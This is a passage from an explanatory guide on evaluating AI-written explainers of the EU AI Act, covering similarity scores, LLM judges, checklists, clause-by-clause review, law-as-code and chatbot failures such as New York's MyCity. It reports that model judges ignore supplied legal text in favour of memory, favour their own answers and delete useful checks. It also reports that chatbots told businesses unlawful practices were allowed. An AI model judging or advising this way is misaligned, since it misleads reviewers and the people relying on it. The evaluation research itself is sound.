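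Deußer and colleagues recommend reporting the three components separately and always including a test without passages. Their highest combined score, 0.735, shows why the components should be reported separately. The model that earned it listed almost every obligation it could find (coverage 0.877), but its statements had much weaker support (0.693) and more contradictions (0.365) than Qwen's. A compliance team might reasonably prefer Qwen's more cautious answers, but the combined score ranks them lower.

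RePASs also depends on which passages the search retrieves, because it compares the answer with those passages and not with the law. If the search misses an exception, leaving it out of the answer doesn't lower the score. Retrieving more passages can lower the score, since each one may add obligations that the answer has to cover. Deußer and colleagues removed weakly relevant passages partly for this reason.

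Comparing single sentences causes false alarms too. Every model had much higher contradiction scores on Australian court cases than on the Abu Dhabi rules, which Deußer and colleagues attribute partly to arguments that the court had quoted and then rejected. Regulations could cause a similar problem where one sentence states a rule and the next an exception, because an accurate explanation of the exception may contradict the first sentence read alone. Malviya and colleagues found that giving the model several neighbouring sentences together improved the scores of human-written news summaries, but only with the largest entailment model they tried.

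### Using scores to choose what to review

Baral recommends using automatic scores to decide which clauses a person reads first, and never to certify that a simplified clause is safe to publish. *Privacy Washing* similarly uses entailment models as a first screen before other models check the results.

Suppose the logistics company has 200 sentences of AI-written guidance on the AI Act. It could match each sentence to its source clause, run an entailment model in both directions and give a compliance officer the lowest-scoring sentences first. Based on the LexFlip results, removed negations and changed amounts should tend to appear near the top. Sentences that assign a duty to the wrong party might well be at the bottom, so the officer would still have to check who bears the duty in every sentence.

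A pass mark would not work as well as a ranked list. Exact quotations averaged only 0.78 on the entailment score, so a pass mark of 0.9 would reject many of them. A much lower mark would approve some sentences that reverse a duty, because in about 7 percent of LexFlip's pairs the edited sentence scored at least as high as the original. Nobody appears to have measured how many errors compliance staff would find with a ranked list compared with reading the guidance in order.

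## Using a language model to judge an explainer

A similarity score is a single number, so the reviewer has to work out what lowered it. An LLM judge can also name the clause that changed and give a reason, which the reviewer can check. The judge's results depend heavily on its instructions, as the LexFlip test showed.

### Judging one claim at a time

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Split the explainer into single claims. "Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months" makes at least four: who has the duty, that it is a duty, which logs it covers and for how long.
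2. Pair each claim with the provision it restates and any definition the provision depends on.
3. Ask the model whether the text supports the claim, and have it write a short reason before it answers pass or fail.
4. Repeat the question a few times, because the answers can vary.
5. Combine the verdicts. For compliance, a single failed claim should send the explainer to a person, since one failure in fifty would barely change an average.

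Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, tested a similar method on answers to questions about contracts. Four lawyers had told the researchers that they typically review an answer by checking its statements one by one against the document. LeMAJ has Claude 3.5 Sonnet split the answer into "legal data points" and tag each one as correct, incorrect or irrelevant. The model then adds any important points the answer left out and tags them as missing.

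In one example, an answer about payment terms had two correct points and one irrelevant one. It left out that the supplier may suspend its services if the customer pays late. The scores are:

Correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect) = 2/2 = 1

Precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant) = 2/3

Recall = correct / (correct + missing) = 2/3

LeMAJ combines precision and recall into a relevance score, which is also 2/3 here. A single overall grade would not show that the answer was accurate but incomplete.

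LeMAJ's correctness scores correlated at 0.70 with lawyers' grades on 170 answers about public contracts, compared with at most 0.20 for word-overlap and embedding scores. The researchers had deliberately made 20 of the answers wrong or partly wrong. On answers about the company's own contracts, the correlation was only 0.26, but more than 90 percent of those answers were fully correct, so a few disagreements could change the correlation a lot. The relevance score, the only one that counts missing points, correlated at 0.35 and 0.37 on the two sets of answers.

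Two lawyers also agreed more often on correctness when they graded the answers point by point, giving the same grade to 88 percent of them, compared with 77 percent when they graded the answers whole. Their agreement on relevance hardly changed (54 percent point by point and 53 percent whole).

Enguehard and colleagues suggest that lawyers could save up to half the review time by skipping the answers that score highest. But the correlation for relevance is about 0.35, so some of the skipped answers could easily have gaps.

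### One grade or a checklist

LeMAJ leaves the model to decide what a complete answer contains, whereas a checklist lets a person decide this in advance. Virgolin and colleagues chose checklists for the AI Act challenge because, in early trials, the judge agreed with the question's author more often when it marked separate points than when it compared the answer with a reference answer.

The table is a possible checklist for explaining Article 26(6) to the logistics company. The explainer passes only if every answer is yes.

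| Check | Error it would catch |
|---|---|
| Does the explainer put the duty on the organisation that uses the system? | Wrong addressee |
| Does it present keeping the logs as mandatory? | Changed obligation strength |
| Does it limit the duty to logs that a high-risk system generates automatically? | Scope error |
| Does it limit the duty to logs under the company's control? | Dropped condition |
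| Does it say that the period must suit the system's intended purpose? | Dropped condition |
| Does it give six months as the minimum? | Changed threshold |
| Does it say that other laws can set a longer or shorter period? | Dropped exception |
| Does every duty in it appear in Article 26(6)? | Invented duty |

The last check works only if the judge has the text of the article. In the AI Act challenge, the judge received the question, the answer and the checklist, but not the law. A checklist also has to fit the explainer's intended reader. A bank's checklist would need a line about financial services documentation, but that line would lead the judge to wrongly fail a good explainer for the logistics company.

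The wording of the checks can matter more than the choice of judge. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), three Claude models graded reports on security flaws in simulated cloud systems. Each judge passed at least 96 percent of the correct reports when a person had written the checks, but at most 4 percent when a model had written them. Nearly all the correct reports that were failed had been graded against checks that demanded something the task had not asked for, such as advice on fixing the flaw.

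Checks that sound reasonable can also be too strict. On a set of answers that people had rated for faithfulness, ten generic checks passed only 41 percent of the faithful answers, while a single overall verdict passed 81 percent. The checks caught slightly more of the unfaithful answers (95 percent against 88). Even if each of ten checks wrongly failed just 5 percent of good answers, independently of the others, only about 60 percent of good answers would pass all ten.

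When the judges gave a single verdict without a checklist, they had the opposite problem. They passed every correct security report, but also 75 to 100 percent of the reports that had missed a flaw.

Asking a model to improve the checklist made it worse. Claude models deleted 186 checks while revising. Of these, 78 had caught an error that no other check caught, and only 2 had ever failed a correct output. Asgari and colleagues recommend reporting how many good outputs pass and how many bad ones fail, instead of overall accuracy. A checklist that fails nearly everything scores 89 percent accuracy if 90 percent of the test outputs are bad.

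### How often judges agree with experts

In the AI Act challenge, a human reviewer agreed with the judge, GPT-5.4, on all 50 sampled decisions. The sample was harder than a random one because 26 of the decisions came from cases where the judge had failed an answer or changed its verdict between rounds. In two of these cases, the judge had passed the answer twice and failed it once, and the sample happened to include a pass. If the sample had included the fail in both cases, agreement would have been 48 out of 50.

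Only 35 of the decisions were about the content of an answer, and the other 15 were about its tone. A judge with an 8 percent error rate would still get all 35 right about once in 20 tries, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 8 percent. Questions had 2.6 points on average, so at 8 percent per point, about a fifth of the questions would have at least one point marked wrongly. That could change the order of the top four systems.

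The review also tested only whether the judge had applied the checklist, because the reviewer was instructed never to question the checklist's points. When the judge failed an answer for opening with "not necessarily" instead of a clear "no", the reviewer could agree with the judge even if the law doesn't support a clear "no".

Larger legal tests found more disagreement between model judges and people. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with three attorneys on 341 checklist items and found 5.6 percent false passes and 7.0 percent false failures. The model still matched the attorneys' majority view at least as well as the individual attorneys did. The judge in *LexRubric* (2026) agreed with legal experts on 79 percent of items. On questions about statutes, the judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) agreed with people 88 percent of the time. Most of its errors came from being too strict,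 such as failing an accurate answer for not being specific enough. For compliance, an overly strict judge wastes some of a reviewer's time but is safer than a lenient one.

Language models may be worse at judging text written by a model, which includes every explainer discussed here. In *BenGER* (2026), a test on German law, GPT-5.4-mini met a statistical standard for replacing an expert when it graded solutions by people, but not when it graded solutions by models. This evidence is only suggestive because the test had few human reviewers.

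A related task is judging whether a company complies with the law. Ten models rated the documentation extracts in *AIReg-Bench*, and their agreement with the legal experts' median rating ranged from 0.62 for o3 mini to 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 is full agreement. Some models were too lenient, including o3 mini, which rated 54 percent of the extracts higher than the experts did and only 2 percent lower.

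### Judges often miss omissions

The strongest evidence about omissions comes from medicine. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied AI-written notes of medical consultations. They listed the facts in each transcript and corrected the note until it contained them all. Then they made 500 copies with one error each, removing a fact from 298 and adding or altering one in 202.

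Eight simple judges each read the whole note and gave one overall verdict or score. They differed in whether they checked only for support or also for completeness, whether they answered yes or no or gave a score, and whether they ran once or eight times. When the flawed note had added or altered content, the judges scored it below the correct one 79 to 94 percent of the time, counting ties as half. For omissions, the rate was only 50 to 63 percent, where guessing would give 50.

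In real use, a judge has no correct note to compare against. The table shows how often each method flagged a note with an omission, and how often it wrongly flagged a complete one.

| Method | Omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Score for support and completeness, eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes or no for support and completeness, eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| List the facts, then check each in the note | 24.6% | 2.7% |
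| The same two steps in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Fox and colleagues explain that the judges are worse at catching omissions than added content because an omission leaves no text to point at. Changing the prompt's wording, asking more often and having software rewrite the prompt changed how many notes the judges flagged, but did not make them usefully better at telling good notes from bad ones. More reasoning helped somewhat with omissions, but it also helped with added content, so the gap between the two remained.

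The methods that worked replaced "Is anything missing?" with many specific questions, such as "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?" How the verdicts were combined also mattered. One missing fact in about 38 hardly changes an average, so the version with separate checks flagged any note that lacked a critical fact. Even the best method missed most omissions. Neither method worked when the note repeated the removed fact elsewhere, and both raised far more false alarms on real notes.

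### Would the same happen with law?

The explanation isn't specific to medicine, so some of the problem probably carries over to explainers of laws and regulations. Similarly, judges without a checklist passed most of the security reports that had missed a flaw.

Some omissions should be easier to find in legal explainers than in medical notes. If a medical note leaves out an allergy, every remaining sentence is still true. Leaving out a legal condition, such as the one about control in Article 26(6), makes the remaining sentence too broad, so a strict judge can catch the omission by comparing that sentence with the law. Omitting a whole duty, such as the rule for banks, would be much harder to notice because it doesn't make any remaining sentence false.

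Checking against a list of facts also takes less work in law, because a lawyer can write one checklist for Article 26(6) and reuse it until the law changes, whereas every medical consultation needs its own. Deciding which omissions matter is harder. In the medical study, two models barely agreed on which facts were important (0.18 on a scale where 1 is full agreement). A different pair with a written guide reached 0.66. In an explainer, a fact's importance also depends on the reader. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with explainers of legislation.

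### Judges that rely on memory

A language model can check an explainer's faithfulness only if its verdict depends on the legal text it receives. Sadhu and colleagues found that models rarely changed their compliance verdicts when the rule in the prompt was missing, wrong or reversed. Those models were judging cases, not explainers, but a judge that behaved the same way would approve an explainer that matched its memory of the law. If the law had been amended, it would approve an outdated explainer written by a model with the same outdated memory.

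Having the models quote the relevant clause before giving a verdict did not make any of them significantly more accurate, and one became less accurate on the cases where changing the rule had never changed the largest model's verdict. The study may overstate the problem because its standard prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule, which would cut off Article 26(6) partway through its exception. The effect also varies by task. The largest model's verdicts changed in 32 percent of the tests on a set of contract clauses, compared with 8 percent on the main dataset.

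Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested judges more directly in *Judging Against the Reference*. They told 13 models to mark answers against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. A judge that followed its instructions would pass an answer that matched the wrong reference. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent when the replacement was random, and from 99.1 to 77.1 percent when it was plausible. Detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem.

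GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every dataset, and a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering lost far less than the version that doesn't, so newer reasoning models may be much better judges. However, *Task Matters* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had more difficulty than other models when a text contradicted what it had learned in training, and suggests that stronger models may not fix the bias.

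Changing the rule, as with the two versions of Article 4, is also a good way to test a judge. If a judge is given a copy of Article 26(6) altered to "nine months" and still passes an explainer with "six months", it isn't using the text.

### When the same model writes and judges

A model that misreads a provision while writing is likely to misread it the same way while judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models used as judges accept wrong answers when they would have made the same mistake, so they overrate less accurate models, especially those from their own developer.

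Judges may also prefer their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher on average than the other judges did, and differences in quality didn't explain the gap. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no such preference among three model families after adjusting for quality, so the size of the bias probably depends on the models and the task. Enguehard and colleagues used an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the answers and a later version to judge them, but two versions of one model may well share mistakes.

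This evidence supports using a judge from another developer, but its errors won't be fully independent of the writer's. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how far the errors of nine judges overlapped. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is:

Independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the formula gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 5 percent of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

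A panel of models can still judge better than one model. *GPBam* (2026) cites a study of German exam scripts in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single model. Agreement among the models is weaker evidence that their scores are accurate. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges agreed with one another on how comprehensive an analysis was (0.41) more than three human annotators did (0.09), but the models' scores correlated only weakly with the human average. The human scores were too inconsistent for any judge to match closely.

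Panels may be least useful where lawyers disagree about what a provision means. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three Thai examiners and 26 models graded the same bar exam answers. One examiner read the grading rules differently from the other two, and none of the models reproduced that examiner's reading. An explainer that presents a contested rule as settled could therefore pass every judge on a panel.

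## Checking an explainer clause by clause against the law

Similarity scores and LLM judges can point to doubtful sentences, but someone still has to compare the explainer with the law. A compliance team could do this in seven steps:

1. Decide which date the explainer has to be right for, and save the law in force on that date.
2. List every provision that affects the answer, including definitions, exceptions and transitional rules.
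3. Break each duty into its parts (addressee, obligation strength, required act, scope, conditions, thresholds, exceptions and dates) and enter them in a table.
4. Have someone who hasn't seen the law or that table fill in the same parts from the explainer alone.
5. Compare the two tables part by part.
6. For each statement in the explainer, quote the passage of law that supports it.
7. For each duty in the first table, mark where it appears in the explainer.

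Step 6 catches invented duties, because no passage will support them. Step 7 catches dropped duties, which leave nothing in the explainer to check.

### Fixing the version and listing the provisions

The current consolidated text of the AI Act, which merges the 2024 Act with its amendments, is numbered 02024R1689-20260727 (Eduverse, *Obligations of providers and deployers*). The last eight digits are the version date. A team that records this number for each explainer it checks can later tell which ones it checked against an older text.

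If there is no consolidated text yet, a team shouldn't rely on a model to produce one. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) cites a study in which language models got only half of single steps exactly right when merging amendments into German statutes.

The Korean rules on which firms count as small or medium-sized, which Bae studied, show why the list needs transitional rules. Some firms above the size limits in March 2017 still counted as small or medium-sized because a rule attached to a 2014 amendment, outside the main text of the statute, preserved their status until 31 March 2018. Bae wrote a program to decide each firm's status and compared the results with what listed firms had disclosed. Adding the transitional rule raised agreement from 83–86 percent to 89–90 percent for the financial years 2015 to 2017.

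For the logistics company's recruitment tool, the list would start with Article 26. It would also need Article 3 for the definitions, Article 6 for the high-risk class, Article 79 for the meaning of "risk", Article 113 for the dates and Article 111(2) for systems already on the market. Data protection law belongs on the list too, because Article 26(9) refers to the impact assessments that law requires. So does employment law, which Article 26(7) mentions only in general terms.

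### Reading the explainer without the law

The person who fills in the second table should not have seen the first. Someone who has just read "to the extent such logs are under their control" may well read that condition into "keep the tool's logs". Beauchemin and colleagues suspected that their raters had similarly filled in context that the model never had.

A model that fills in the explainer's table should also work in a new session that contains only the explainer. Bae discarded a first round of tests because the model had run inside the project folder, and 33 of its 78 logs contained the names of evaluation files. In that round, the model named the correct revenue limit in every case, even when the prompt contained no law. When Bae repeated the test in an isolated folder, the model did so in 60 percent of cases.

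The first table can also be wrong, since it records one person's reading of the law. Bae cites a study in which legally trained people turned the Australian Copyright Act into code and reached different results unless they had first agreed on the key terms. Two people could fill in the table separately and discuss the differences before anyone looks at the explainer.

### A worked run on Article 26

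Suppose the logistics company receives this fictional explainer in December 2026:

> Since 2 August 2026, you must keep the recruitment tool's logs for at least six months (Article 26(6)). You must ensure the input data is relevant and sufficiently representative (Article 26(4)). If you have reason to think the tool presents a risk, you must inform the provider and the regulator without undue delay (Article 26(5)). Before you start using the tool, you should inform the staff it affects (Article 26(7)).

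All four citations are right, so a reviewer who only looked up the paragraph numbers would find no problem. The table compares the explainer part by part with the European Commission's copy of Article 26 and the current application date, leaving out most of the parts that match.

| Paragraph | Part | The law | The explainer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26(6) | Strength | "shall" | "must" | Match |
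| 26(6) | Condition | Logs under the deployer's control | None | Dropped condition |
| 26(6) | Threshold | A period that suits the intended purpose, at least six months | At least six months | Dropped condition |
| 26(6) | Exception | Unless other EU or national law provides otherwise | None | Dropped exception |
| 26(6) | Date | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 | Wrong date |
| 26(4) | Condition | To the extent the deployer controls the input data | None | Dropped condition |
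| 26(5) | Required act | Inform, and suspend use | Inform | Dropped duty |
| 26(5) | Definition | "Risk" as in Article 79(1) | Any risk | Scope error |
| 26(7) | Strength | "shall" | "should" | Changed strength |
| 26(7) | Required act | Inform workers' representatives and affected workers | Inform affected staff | Dropped duty |

The team finds nine errors in four sentences. It catches the wrong date only because it first settled which version of the law to check against, and the error about risk only because its list included Article 79.

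The table leaves out another difference. The law requires the company to inform "the provider or distributor", but the explainer mentions only the provider. Informing the provider is enough, so a company that follows the explainer would comply on this point. A lawyer could reasonably leave the wording as it is.

Step 7 then goes through Article 26 in order. The explainer omits the duties to use the tool according to its instructions (paragraph 1), assign competent people to oversee it (paragraph 2), and monitor it and report serious incidents (paragraph 5). It also omits the duties to use the provider's information for any data protection impact assessment (paragraph 9), tell applicants about the tool (paragraph 11) and cooperate with the authorities (paragraph 12). Paragraph 8 covers public authorities and paragraph 10 covers police use of biometric systems, so neither applies to the company.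 Whether the gaps are errors depends on the explainer's stated scope. They would be serious omissions in an explainer titled "Your duties under Article 26" but might be acceptable in one titled "Four duties to prepare for".

A real briefing by Agent Liability EU makes a similar date error. It treats 2 August 2026 as a hard deadline, including for high-risk systems already in use. The July amendment has since superseded that date, but applying it to systems already in use was too broad even under the 2024 text, because Article 111(2) already exempted most existing systems whose design stays the same. The same exemption could mean that none of the four duties in the fictional explainer will ever apply to the company.

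### Why a real quotation may not support the sentence

A citation check has to establish whether the cited provision exists, whether the quotation matches its text, and whether the quotation supports everything in the explainer's sentence. Software can reliably check the first two if it requires an exact match. Liu and colleagues also accepted quotations with a BERTScore of at least 0.9, but Baral's altered sentences averaged 0.98 on one version of that score, so a quotation with "may" in place of "must" could easily pass.

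The third question needs a careful reader. Blue Note Logic prints the source text below each of its summaries, and its entry on serious incidents quotes Article 26(5) correctly. The law requires deployers to inform "first the provider, and then the importer or distributor" and the authorities. The summary contradicts this by listing "the provider, importer or distributor" and the authorities without the order, which could suggest that telling the distributor is enough.

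A quotation can also be accurate but too short. Article 26(6) contains the words "shall keep the logs automatically generated by that high-risk AI system", but the conditions come straight after them. Quoting whole sentences helps, as does marking the words that support each part of the statement. If the explainer includes "send the logs to the regulator once a year", the reviewer will find no words to mark.

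An explainer can cite a provision on the right general subject that doesn't contain the duty it describes. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 26 Deployer Obligations Complete Guide* cites Article 26(9) for the duty to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights, but that duty is in Article 27. Article 26(9) covers the assessment that data protection law requires. The two assessments are easy to confuse, particularly since the amended Article 27, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, lets a company cross-refer from one to the other.

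### Which steps need a lawyer

| Step | What software can do | What a lawyer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the version | Download the text and watch for amending acts | Confirm which version governs the facts |
| List the provisions | Follow cross-references and find defined terms | Add rules that no cross-reference leads to, such as national law |
| Fill in the parts from the law | Draft the table | Correct it and settle disputed readings |
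| Fill in the parts from the explainer | Draft the table in a separate session | Usually nothing, since a careful colleague can check it |
| Compare the tables | Flag different numbers, dates and verbs | Decide whether different words mean the same thing |
| Find supporting quotations | Check that each quotation is exact | Decide whether it supports the whole sentence |
| Trace the duties | List duties with no match | Decide which ones the reader needs |

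The lawyer's largest task is the table of the law, which the team can reuse for every explainer of the same provisions until the law changes.

*CTRAG* (Roman, Rafferty and Devereux, 2026) describes software, built for a Big Four accounting firm, that checks company documents against 240 compliance questions, each marked pass or fail by expert analysts. Its recall was 85 percent, so it missed about one in seven of the cases it should have found. Checking an explainer against a statute is a different task and may be easier, because both texts are short. The result still suggests that a person should review the parts that software marks as matching, as well as those it flags.

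### Writing the provision as code

Another way to check an explainer is to write the law as a program or a logical formula and run test cases through it. The most useful cases are at the edges of the rule, such as a log that is one day short of six months old.

For a small example, take this question about the logistics company: must it still hold a particular log five months after the tool created it? The answer depends on three yes-or-no facts. H means that the system is high-risk, C that the log is under the company's control, and X that another law requires the company to delete it sooner. Leaving aside the application dates, the law and the fictional explainer become:

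Law = H and C and not X

Explainer = H

The two formulas give different answers in three of the eight combinations of the three facts. In all three, the system is high-risk, and the log is outside the company's control or another law requires deletion, or both. These differences come from the dropped condition and the dropped exception in the comparison table. A *solver*, a program that searches for inputs meeting given conditions, can find such cases automatically even when a rule has dozens of conditions.

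The formula works because the question was about five months. At seven months, the answer depends on whether a longer period is "appropriate to the intended purpose", which no program can calculate. A person has to choose a period, such as a year, and enter it. Bae found a similar limit in German rules that set how many of certain operations a hospital must perform each year. Hospitals below the minimum may still qualify, depending on whether insurers have "justified substantial doubts" about them. The share that qualified rose from 34 to 64 percent over the four years studied, which a program based on the threshold alone could not have predicted.

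Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) designed the programming language Catala so that each paragraph of a statute has its own matching piece of code, which lets a lawyer check the two side by side. Catala uses *default logic*, in which a general rule applies unless a higher-priority exception does. Statutes use "unless" in the same way, so an exception can stay in its own paragraph. Merigoux and colleagues used Catala to express parts of US tax law and the French family benefits calculation.

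Once a rule is in code, a solver can also look for results that should be impossible. *Closing the Loop* (2026) gives the example of checking whether any input produces a negative amount of tax. For Article 26(6), a team could check whether any input allows the company to delete its logs before six months when no other law permits it. If one does, either the code or the team's understanding of the rule is wrong.

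### How well models translate law into code

Writing law as code by hand takes hours for each section of a tax statute. *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) therefore tests whether models can write Catala code. It uses 591 pairs of French provisions and their Catala code, mostly on tax and benefits, with 89 kept for testing.

GPT-4.1 wrote valid Catala for 2 percent of the test provisions when it had no examples, and for 89 percent when it had 16. The best models the team trained on the other pairs reached 93 percent. "Valid" means only that the code follows Catala's grammar. The team did not run the code on cases, and its other scores measured how closely the code resembled the human version.

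The errors are similar to those in explainers. In one provision, the model left out an exception that began with "sauf" ("except") and added a start date that wasn't in the text. In a housing-benefit rule, it kept a figure in force until the end of 2023, while the human version ended it before October. Lorenzo and colleagues think the code could save people time but don't claim that anyone could use it unedited.

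Later work has had better results on more structured material. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could turn US tax forms and their instructions into code. In a single pass, GPT-6's code got 95 percent of test returns completely right, Claude Opus 5.5's got 53 percent and a small open model's got none. The researchers then let the models correct their code using a separate set of worked tax returns. GPT-6 reached 100 percent with both the researchers' own method, which repairs one cell of a form at a time, and a simpler one. Claude Opus 5.5 did better with the simpler method (95 percent against 85), so the worked examples probably mattered more than the method.

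Han and colleagues chose forms because they are more concrete than statutes. But the forms' instructions are also official explanations of the law, and Blank and Osofsky found that the tax agency's guides sometimes misstate it. Code that follows the instructions perfectly would reproduce any errors in them.

The work closest to compliance rules is *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements*, by Xue, Chen and Zhang (2026). Their system turns regulations into IF-THEN requirements and writes test cases, including some exactly at each numerical limit. On 19 financial documents, its requirements scored 89 percent against expert versions on a measure that combines precision and recall. The system could turn 78 percent of its requirements into automatic tests.

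### When the translation is wrong

A program can test an explainer against the law only if the program represents the law correctly. A published example from Xue and colleagues shows how this can fail. A New York Stock Exchange rule defines a "block" of shares as at least 10,000 shares, or a quantity with a market value of at least $200,000. Their IF-THEN version of the rule replaces "market value" with "price". If "price" means the price of one share, a trade of 9,000 shares at $25 each is worth $225,000 and counts as a block under the rule, but not under the IF-THEN version. An accurate explainer of the rule would then fail the test.

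Comparing several independent translations can expose some of these errors. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models each translate ten provisions of EU law into logical trees, then used a solver to find cases where two trees gave different answers. About half of the pairs that overlapped enough to compare disagreed on at least one case. Similar-looking trees disagreed about as often as less similar ones, so checking the structure by eye would not have been enough.

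Some disagreements came from mistakes. Kimi K2.5 treated two conditions in a rule on unfair contract terms as both required, when either was enough. Others reflected legal disputes. Eight models split four to four on how the AI Act's ban on using biometric data to sort people by race applies to a system sold to the police. They disagreed about whether the law-enforcement exception covers any police use or only the use of lawfully acquired data, and the European Commission and civil-society groups also disagree about this. A lawyer should review any explainer that presents either reading as settled.

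The method detects only disagreement between the models, so it misses errors they all share. Each model also received a single article without the definitions in the rest of the law.

Bae instead tested translations against real records. After the Korean transitional rule expired in 2018, it was unclear whether the firms it had protected would get a further three-year grace period. Bae's reading was that they would not, and the firms' disclosures matched it in 130 of the 189 cases where the two readings differed. This is useful evidence of how firms understood the rule, but it doesn't settle what the law means. Most compliance duties have no such records, and Article 26 has none because it doesn't apply yet.

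For most explainers, the comparison table is probably the better use of a lawyer's time. Code makes more sense for rules that have many numbers and exceptions and that many people will rely on, such as the eligibility rules for a benefit.

### Sampling statements for human review

A company with thousands of AI-written statements can't check them all by hand, so it might check a random sample. If the sample has no errors, it is easy to overestimate how accurate the full set is.

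If a share *p* of all statements is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen statements are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the *rule of three*, a team that finds no errors in 60 statements can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is no higher than 3/60, or 5 percent. Errors add up over a whole explainer even at a small rate, so the team may want a lower limit. Lowering it to 1 percent would take 300 statements without an error.

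By the same rule, the perfect score that Han and colleagues report for 51 tax returns is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6 percent. Their published rates for code are all multiples of 2.5 percentage points, which suggests that those tests covered 40 returns. If so, the limit for those tests is about 7 percent.

A sample with a few errors needs a slightly different calculation. Bae checked 200 of the firms' disclosures by hand and could tell whether the label was right in 183 of them. Two of those 183 labels were wrong, an error rate of 1.1 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 3.9 percent. Bae also reported the undecided cases, which is good practice because unclear statements in an explainer may be more likely to be wrong.

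The sample has to be random. If reviewers check only the statements with the lowest similarity scores, they may find more errors, but they can't use the rule of three to estimate how many remain among the others. A team can do both by checking the low-scoring statements first and then drawing a random sample from the rest.

### How many errors reviewers catch

The rule of three also assumes that reviewers notice every error in the statements they check. Nobody appears to have tested this by planting errors in explainers of law and counting how many the reviewers noticed.

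Indirect evidence suggests that reviewers would miss some errors. The lawyers in the study by Enguehard and colleagues sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was correct, though less often when they worked point by point. When two reviewers disagree, at least one is wrong or the law is unclear. The lower disagreement supports the clause-by-clause method, but two reviewers who agree can still have missed the same dropped exception.

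If reviewers catch only a share *s* of the errors in the statements they check, the limit rises to about 3 / (*n* × *s*). For example, if they find no errors in 60 statements but would catch only half of any errors present, the limit is about 10 percent instead of 5 percent.

A team can estimate the share of errors its reviewers catch, *s*, by planting errors. It could take 20 correct statements, introduce one error into each (such as changing "shall" to "should" or deleting "unless"), and mix them into the reviewers' normal work. If the reviewers find 15 of the 20, *s* is about 0.75 and the limit for 60 clean statements is nearly 7 percent. Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate, and reviewers who know about the test may read more carefully than usual.

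## What happens when people rely on a wrong explainer

Readers may act on errors that nobody catches. Most of the documented cases involve chatbots, and journalists, auditors and tribunals uncovered them. They are a poor guide to how often explainers cause harm, because mistakes that a business never discovers go unreported.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023, promising trusted information from more than 2,000 city web pages. On 29 March 2024, the news site The Markup and the local newsroom THE CITY reported that several answers it gave in their tests would lead businesses to break the law. The table draws on two follow-up articles from The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* and *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

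| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a business take a cut of its workers' tips? | Yes | No | Prohibition became permission |
| May a landlord turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | Yes | No, except in rare circumstances | Prohibition became permission |
| May a business refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a 2020 city law | Prohibition became permission, perhaps from outdated text |
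| What is the minimum wage? | No correct figure | A set hourly rate | Missing or wrong threshold |

The chatbot's answers to the same question also varied. A tenant lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if the landlord doesn't make repairs, and the chatbot answered with a flat "no". When The Markup entered the same words twice, both answers were very different from the one the lawyer had received. A reviewer who approved one answer would therefore have learned little about what the next user would see.

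The city kept the chatbot online, improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions it would take. In early 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February. Neither article identifies a business that broke the law because of the chatbot, so harm to businesses is likely but unproven.

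### The Canadian tax agency's chatbot

In 2025 Canada's Auditor General tested Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, with six questions. Charlie answered two correctly, while other public AI tools answered five correctly, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*. The Auditor General, Karen Hogan, told the committee that Charlie had only general information on personal income tax, so it struggled with business tax questions.

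Two correct answers out of six are too few to estimate accuracy reliably, because they are compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 78 percent. The result also comes from an older kind of software. Charlie was still a rule-based system at the time, the journalist Escoto reported.

The Canada Revenue Agency announced in *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025) that its chatbot would soon cover more than 18,000 web pages, up from 6,000, and released a generative version in November 2025. The agency's tests before release showed about 90 percent accuracy, but it couldn't confirm that figure for real conversations, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025).

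### A missed deadline and a misclassified director

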